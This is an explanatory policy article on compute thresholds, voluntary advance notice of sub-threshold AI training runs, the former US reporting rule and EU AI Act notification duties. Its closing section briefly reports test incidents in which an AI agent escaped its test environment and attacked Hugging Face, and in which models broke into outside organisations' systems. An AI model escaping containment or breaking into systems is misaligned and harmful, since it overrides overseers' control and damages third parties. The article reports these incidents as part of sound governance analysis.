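# Voluntary advance notice of AI training runs below reporting thresholds

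## Training compute, reporting thresholds and voluntary advance notice

Several governments require, or have required, AI developers to report their largest models to a public authority. Most of these rules apply above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets its reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law starts at 10^26. A training run below the applicable threshold is a sub-threshold run, and its developer does not have to file such a report but can choose to. Voluntary advance notice is information about a planned run that a developer gives to an authority or another outside party before training starts, without being required to.

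Advance notice of a training run below the reporting threshold is useful only if some of these runs deserve attention, and there is good reason to think they do. Regulators want to know how capable and how dangerous a model will be. Nobody can measure that before the model exists, so the rules use compute as a proxy, though it tracks capability and danger only loosely. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, while the legal threshold stays fixed.

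### Counting the compute of a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input text to predict what comes next. During training, the computer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.

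Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

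Developers can estimate the total from two figures they settle before they start:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work out the correction. The formula suits large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either this formula or a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach.

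Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under 10^25 FLOP. By the hardware method, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second and running at half that speed, would take about three weeks to do this much computation.

Suppose the developer then finds the finished model weak at programming and adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The developer planned a sub-threshold run in good faith and crossed the threshold because of a decision it made later. Even the original estimate of 9 × 10^24 did not place the run clearly below the threshold. The European Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30 per cent, and 30 per cent either side of that estimate gives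 a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

The answer also depends on which stages of training count. The AI Act counts the compute used for everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count pretraining alone. They argued that the research linking compute to performance dealt with pretraining, and that measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning would make little difference, because it usually took around 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. This was a fair description in 2024, but it has become outdated as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning. In the example, the extra training uses 22 per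 cent as much compute as pretraining, and the developer must report the model if all of it counts, as under the AI Act, but not if only pretraining does.

### Why regulators chose compute

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do harm in more ways. Heim and Koessler added that compute is easy to calculate and that developers who cut it to get under a threshold normally end up with a worse model. They also noted that compute tracks spending, so a high threshold leaves universities and small companies alone.

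*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, compares the quantities that a rule could use as thresholds by when each can be measured, which is what matters most for advance notice. A developer can estimate compute before training, if only to budget for the run. Results on dangerous-capability tests are available only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release. A notice sent before training can therefore describe the run's planned compute, data and purpose and include a forecast of the model's capabilities, but it cannot include the test results that an authority would most like to see.

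Compute also appeals to regulators because outsiders can in principle check it. Data centre owners know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at existing compute rules and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. Bommasani and colleagues cited an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that when a company alone decides whether a rule covers it, very few companies may conclude that it does. This is a particular problem below a threshold, because an authority that receives nothing cannot tell a small run from a large one that its developer miscounted or chose not to mention.

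### Reports, notices and designation

An authority can come to know about a model, or bring it under stricter rules, in four ways that people easily confuse.

| | Who acts | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after crossing | The developer, under a legal duty | Once training compute has passed the threshold | The developer's records of compute spent |
| Anticipatory notice | The developer, under a legal duty | As soon as it knows that the run will pass the threshold | A forecast from planned parameters, tokens and chips |
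| Voluntary advance notice | The developer, by choice | Before training | Whatever the developer decides to share |
| Designation | The authority | Usually once the model exists, whatever its compute | Test results, number of users, warnings from experts |

Suppose that in January the developer of the model with 100 billion parameters plans only a pretraining run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it tells the authority then, it gives voluntary advance notice. In April it decides to add the reinforcement learning, which will take the total past 10^25. Under a rule like the EU's, it must now send an anticipatory notice before the extra training begins. If the rule required a report only after the total crossed 10^25, the developer would not have to report until the reinforcement learning was half done. If it dropped the extra training, it would have no duty to report, but an authority with the power of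 designation could still apply the stricter rules to the finished model if it did unusually well on tests or had a great many users.

If the developer had planned both stages in January, the letter it sent that month would have been compulsory, even with the same wording. Whether a notice is voluntary depends on what the developer expects to do, which usually only the developer knows.

Voluntary notice does not change the model's legal position, because the run is still below the threshold and the duties that apply above it do not take effect. However, the notice may give an authority its first reason to consider designating the model. A developer that wants to avoid the stricter rules therefore has a reason not to give notice, especially if it expects the model to be highly capable.

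### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better data, model designs and training procedures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found these gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two and a half years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests and models on a common scale and estimated a much faster improvement in efficiency, about sixfold a year. On that estimate, a developer that needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain level of capability could reach it with 10^25 about 15 months later, and the new training run would fall below any threshold set between those two figures.

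In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected this to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. By the end of 2026 it had affected even frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

How much runs below a reporting threshold matter depends on what the threshold is for. They are a serious concern if it is meant to catch any model with a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, because the danger is the same however little compute the model took, and more developers can afford that compute each year. If the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models of the time, older capabilities can fall below it without much loss, because authorities and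 defenders have had a year or two to study them. In that case, sub-threshold runs are a serious concern only when efficient models are themselves at the frontier, which is the situation Kaplan described.

But as developers spend more on chips, more models pass any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

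So a fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss important ones, and proposals to change the existing thresholds go in opposite directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's figure from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American figure from 10^26 to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure.

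### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds make a modest claim for them. Heim and Koessler called compute an initial filter. In their view, passing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's notice and oblige the developer to examine it, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues came to much the same view. They advised against using compute alone, and thought that if regulators used it at all, it would probably work best as a first screen that takes little effort to apply.

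Using a compute threshold as a filter works well when a harmless model exceeds it, because the developer files some papers and runs some tests, and the regulator moves on. It works less well when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because the closer examination that would reveal the danger never starts. The regulator can still designate the model later if someone notices it, but voluntary advance notice is one of the few ways to correct the error beforehand.

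Critics think compute thresholds miss a great deal. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base a rule on. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which are a first screen and can therefore use a rough measure. Bommasani and colleagues listed weaknesses that apply even to a rough screen. Models for images, speech and text need very different amounts of compute, and compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. Compute is also hard to count when a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation, because much of the small model's ability comes from computation that went into the large one.

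The objection to training compute thresholds that has gained the most ground concerns inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A developer can get more capability without further training by letting a finished model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with more inference. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raised the same threat to compute thresholds, but noted that many of these techniques reached a plateau beyond which more inference did not help, and that getting past it took substantial research. An old model with an enormous inference budget would therefore not automatically match a new one.

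Ansari still keeps training compute as a useful pre-screen, so the paper is closer to Heim and Koessler than its criticism suggests. Both sides accept that compute should not be the only test, but they disagree about how many dangerous models a compute screen will miss, and the evidence since 2024 favours the critics. Inference also limits what a developer can report in advance. Before training, the developer can state the size of the run fairly accurately, but it may not know how much inference compute it or its customers will later use with the model. An authority that wanted to know would need a second notice at deployment.

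## The US reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

The United States had a federal reporting threshold for just under fifteen months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. One section required the Department of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the permanent rule to implement that section.

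### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

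The order also set numerical thresholds that applied until the Department of Commerce wrote its own. The Secretary then had to update the department's thresholds regularly. The department proposed only small changes in its draft rule of September 2024.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
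| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, all in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work as one computer. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster that size, running at half its rated speed, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks.

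The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Bullock (2024) explained in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information from industry, and that governments had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Act was an emergency law and that AI reporting in peacetime was not an emergency. Bullock thought the objection was reasonable as policy but weak in law, because the Act's broad definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure and homeland security.

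### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. That month, the news article *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* quoted Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model. By September, major AI developers and computing providers had sent their first answers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

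No results from the pilot survey are public. The press release for the draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), mentions the survey but gives no findings. It is not known how many companies answered, how many planned runs they disclosed, or whether the answers changed any decision. This is largely because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

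Some of the survey's questions can be guessed from an industry complaint, *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies. SIIA wanted less emphasis on whether a developer would "pause" its work and more room to explain what outside evaluators do. It also expected the survey's list of benchmarks to need revision. The department had apparently asked about all three topics, so its questions went well beyond the size of a training run.

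### How the proposed rule would have worked

The draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have turned the one-off survey into a permanent system run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls. It covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone else in the country. They would have had to report if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or building a cluster above the threshold, or if they planned to do either within the next six months.

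A company that decided in March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations over the summer would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, listing every reportable activity it planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete notification or incomplete answers, and seven days to respond if the bureau wanted something clarified. The questions would have had to cover the subjects named in the order, but the bureau could have added others.

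The company would have emailed again in July, October and January for as long as it had something to report. Once it had nothing to report, it still had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. It could then stop emailing until it planned another large run or cluster.

The reports covered plans for the next six months, so they gave advance notice, but they were due only on fixed dates. A company that settled its plans on 16 April could wait until 15 July to report them. With 100,000 H100 chips, it could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations by mid-May.

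The draft also left some doubt about what to count. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the threshold applied to a "training run", which the draft defined as any process by which a model learns from data, and it was unclear whether a company had to add the stages together. Pretraining with 9 × 10^25 operations and then reinforcement learning with 2 × 10^25 would cross the threshold as one run but not as two. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count.

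The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It also said that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Almost every model then available had therefore come from a run below the threshold, and the rule mainly provided information about the next generation of models.

### Burden, leaks and coverage

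The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them. CCIA and SIIA called this far too low and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), wanted annual reports only, because each one would need work from engineers, testers, lawyers and staff who forecast computing demand. The Center for AI Policy, in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), supported quarterly reports and considered the cost minimal compared with that of developing a large model. The Center has the better argument on cost, because even ten times the bureau's estimate would be less than two employees' working year at each company, and these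 companies could afford some of the largest computers in the world.

The fear of leaks was better founded. A company's plans for its next model are among its most valuable secrets, and the bureau proposed to receive them by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does not help if an intruder can read the inbox. The Center for AI Policy, which backed the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform instead. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the reports exempted from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see government records. SIIA asked the bureau to clarify whether they would be exempt. Anthropic asked for secure handling and OpenAI asked for limits on how the government could use the information, but Bullock found that neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself.

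Other commenters thought the rule would cover too few models. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that a compute threshold could overlook highly capable models trained with less compute, and recommended thresholds based on performance. Such thresholds would have covered some of these models, but only after they were trained.

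In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, accepted compute as the best measure available but expected it to become less useful over time. It thought that within five years developers might match the best models of 2024 with a fraction of the compute, and asked the bureau to revise the thresholds twice a year. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also wanted a review every six months, but it had nearly the opposite concern, that an unchanged threshold would come to cover ordinary developers as well as those at the frontier. Both concerns were reasonable, but revising the compute figure could not have addressed both.

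Encode Justice also found a gap in the biological threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. If that means more than half, a developer could avoid the threshold by adding other data. On that reading, neither threshold would have covered a general model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, 40 per cent of them spent on biological sequences, even though it would have used 360 times the biological threshold on those sequences alone.

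Several groups worried about what might happen between quarterly reports. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* proposed that companies have five days to report any sudden gain in capability with imminent consequences for national defence. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, would have given them one week to report unforeseen behaviour. Encode Justice wanted the bureau to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large new training run and in the two weeks before a release. These proposals would have given the bureau earlier notice of covered developers' work, but would not have required companies below the threshold to report.

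Mozilla asked when an idea for a training run becomes a plan that must be reported. The draft rule did not make clear whether a start-up would have to report a huge run that it had sketched out but did not have the money for. The same question would arise with voluntary advance notice, since an authority that is told of a possible run needs to know how likely it is to happen.

### What a company planning 9 × 10^25 operations could have done

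Suppose that in late 2024 a company planned a single general-purpose run of 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth below the threshold, and wanted the government to know. Neither the order nor the draft rule required the company to report the run or contained a procedure for reporting it voluntarily. The company could have written to the bureau, but the bureau would have had no set way to follow up, because the draft provided for questions only after a company gave notice of an activity above a threshold. The company could also have used the voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made to share safety information with the government. As Bullock noted, these left each company to decide what to share and when.

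The public comments did little to fill the gap. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, came closest by requesting a voluntary reporting pathway for individual employees and third parties. An engineer might have used it to tell the bureau about the run, but it was not designed for the company itself. Palisade Research and Chaudhry also wanted channels for employees, partly so that the bureau would find out if a company's own report was misleading.

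Another difficulty was that a voluntary report would probably have had weaker confidentiality protection than a compulsory one. The draft promised to protect information submitted "under this rule", which may not have covered a letter about a run outside the rule. The company could have invoked the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential business information, but the trade groups did not consider the existing protection explicit enough even for compulsory reports. A cautious lawyer would therefore have had good reason to advise against volunteering anything.

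The government might still have learned of the run through the company's computing cluster. If the cluster could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, the company had to report it, and the bureau's questions would then have covered any planned work on dual-use foundation models. The draft defined those models by their size and abilities and did not mention training compute, so under that wording the bureau could have asked about the smaller run too. The company might have disputed this, because the draft's introduction said the requirements were meant for models that met the technical thresholds. With 50,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed, the company could have finished the run in about six weeks without crossing either threshold.

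A company that had reported a larger model a year earlier would still have been sending the bureau quarterly confirmations. It could truthfully have said in them that it had no reportable activities while it trained a model just below the threshold.

The Secretary could have covered runs below the threshold by lowering it for everyone, but there was no provision for designating a single model. Commerce could probably also have sent the company a survey, since section 705 is broadly worded and the department had chosen the recipients of the January survey itself. It would first have needed to know that the company was worth surveying, which it could have learned from a voluntary notice.

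### Revocation

In October 2024 Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The draft rule never became final, so no company had to send a quarterly notification or confirmation under it. State laws, including California's, still use the 10^26 figure. The federal government addressed advanced models again in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

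## The EU AI Act and notice before the threshold is crossed

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has required developers to tell the European Commission about large training runs, often before training begins. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not. The United States abandoned a similar draft rule in January 2025, which would have set four reporting dates a year. The European deadline instead depends on when a developer learns that its model will cross the threshold, so the developer's plans are as relevant as its records.

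### The presumption and the two-week deadline

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act ties it to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

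Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition or of learning that it will. The two weeks can start before the model meets the condition because, as Recital 112 explains, developers plan training and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know the total before training ends.

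The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out a procedure for this. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer should estimate its total training compute before it starts the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer should keep track of its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. A developer that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training would therefore have to notify the Commission after release.

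Under the guidelines, a developer should also give notice when it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. Suppose the developer planning a pretraining run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP gave each of its last three models a round of reinforcement learning that added a fifth to the model's compute. It can then foresee a total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, whether or not it has formally decided on another such round. Its January letter to the Commission would probably be compulsory, so there is less room for voluntary notice just below the threshold than there first appears to be.

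Article 52 requires the developer to give notice, but not to get permission or wait for a reply. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half its rated speed would complete 10^25 FLOP in about 56 hours. If the developer made its estimate the day before starting, it could cross the threshold well before the two-week deadline. The Act requires notice "without delay", which should rule out deliberate waiting, but it sets no shorter deadline.

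### What the estimate and the notice contain

The AI Act counts more than pretraining, and the European Commission's guidelines give examples of what belongs in the total and what does not.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
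| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model used for distillation |
| | Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn from them |

The exception for distillation matters most for small models. A developer might train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then use it to teach a smaller one with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the parent's answers. The smaller model is below the threshold if it is counted separately. But the guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, and they mention distillation as a reason why the boundaries are hard to draw. They leave open whether the smaller model counts as a version of its parent, in which case the duties that apply to the parent would also apply to it.

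Under the guidelines, the notice should contain the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. It need not include the start date, the purpose of the run or the expected capabilities. Under the American draft, developers would have reported far more, including security measures and test results. The European notice can arrive earlier, but it mainly helps the Commission identify which developers to question. The estimate is also the developer's own, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on how to verify such figures.

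### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission expects such an argument to include benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts of them. It also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's design, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The most informative notices will therefore tend to come from developers that contest the systemic-risk classification.

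The burden of proof is on the developer. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody has to manage. The stricter duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and end if and when it says it agrees with the developer. After that, the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model.

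These arguments may become easier to win. The Commission assesses high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the level required rises as those models improve. The presumption stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Until then, more developers just above the threshold will have a reasonable case that their models are not among the most advanced.

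### Designation below 10^25

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it.

Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria for designation. Recital 111 lists several: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. A European Commission question-and-answer page adds evaluations of the model's capabilities. A developer could describe the data and planned tools before training, but the strongest evidence that a small model matches the leading ones is likely to be test results and user numbers, which are available only after training. The Commission will therefore find it hard to designate a model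 based only on a description of the planned run.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", with reasons, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, which include testing the model. But the panel needs information on which to base its suspicion, and the developer is the obvious source while a model is in training.

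The duties of a designated developer begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. A developer that crosses 10^25 without notifying the Commission is in a worse position. Recital 113 provides for the Commission to designate the model when it finds out. Under the guidelines, the duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the developer may be fined for failing to notify.

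### Developers who modify someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that another company has trained. The European Commission treats a modifier as the developer of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate that compute should use a third of the relevant threshold as the cutoff instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

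This rule can make notice compulsory for a run well below 10^25 FLOP. If the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is 4 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes the developer of the modified model. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission.

The rule also allows a model to cross the threshold without any company having to notify. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the Commission's criterion, the second company does not become the developer, because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute. The first company's own training stayed below the threshold, so it does not have to notify either, although it would have had to if it had done all the training itself. The first company cannot avoid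 notifying by hiring a contractor for the last stage, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and promises to look at each case, so it could still object to an arrangement made to avoid notification. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet the criterion.

### Can a developer notify a smaller run voluntarily?

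A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP may write to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but Article 52 gives the letter no formal standing. Only developers whose model meets the condition in Article 51 have the right to argue that it poses no systemic risk, so a developer below the threshold cannot use a notice to get a ruling that the stricter rules do not apply.

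The condition in Article 51 is high-impact capabilities, and crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption of them. Read literally, Article 52 would require the developer of a much smaller model to notify if the model matched the best in the world. But until the Commission adopts further rules on benchmarks, the guidelines recognise only two triggers: crossing 10^25 and a sufficiently large modification of a model already in the class. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a later page of answers, applies the duty more broadly to developers who know they are building "one of the most advanced models", without mentioning compute.

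A developer with an unusually efficient model could give notice on that basis, but it would then concede that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, the full duties apply from the moment the model has those capabilities.

The Code of Practice is a safer route. Developers can sign this set of commitments, written for the AI Act, to show that they comply. Under the guidelines, a developer whose models pose no systemic risk may also take on the commitments meant for models that do. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the relevant passages. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report covering how they have used the model and expect to use it, with a high-level description of the techniques and assets they intend to use to develop it further over the next six months. A developer that did this for a sub-threshold model would give advance notice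 of the model's later training, but probably not of its first pretraining run, because the report describes a model the developer already has.

Signing the Code does not move a model into the stricter class. The Commission offers signatories more trust and may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out. It has also warned developers of general-purpose models who do not sign to expect more requests for information. These are advantages for a company near the threshold, but a company with no systemic-risk duties has little reason to worry about fines for breaching them.

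The simplest option is to talk to the AI Office. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, especially for models with systemic risk. In 2025 they also invited developers that expected trouble complying, for a general-purpose model they were training or planning, to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. This was close to a request for voluntary advance notice, though it concerned compliance with the Act rather than the dangers of the run. The Commission now describes its informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice.

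A developer that contacts the Commission gets some protection for its secrets, because the Commission promises to keep confidential what it obtains through supervision and monitoring. That wording probably covers a voluntary letter better than the American draft would have. But the Commission does not promise to disregard volunteered information when it considers designating a model.

### The first information requests

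Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. It does not require the Commission to publish the notices it receives. The Commission's guidance and press reports on its first enforcement steps give no count of notices and name no designated model below 10^25 FLOP, so they do not show whether the Commission has ever designated one.

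The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

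More than 30 companies received questions. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reported. Mondaq adds that the companies asked about copyright had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. Staying out of contact with the regulator therefore did not prevent these companies from being questioned.

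The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information", which leaves unclear whether a company has to answer. According to Mondaq, a company that built both an AI system and its underlying model may ignore a simple request when the AI Office is supervising the system, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. Mondaq describes requests about the models themselves as binding, also with fines for false answers, and puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million for failing to comply with information requests. The Commission's guidelines mention only the higher ceiling, which supports Mondaq's figure.

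These fines concern answers to requests, so they probably would not apply to a false notice that a developer sent voluntarily. The AI Office could address this by following up with a formal request on the same points.

The AI Office may not have the people to do so often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If Kumar and Manning are right that more than a hundred models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compulsory notices alone will keep a team of the present size busy. The office also has other sources of information. Mätzler reports that it has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

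### Models still in research or used only inside a company

The requests followed incidents with models that were still being tested. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to models that are still being tested.

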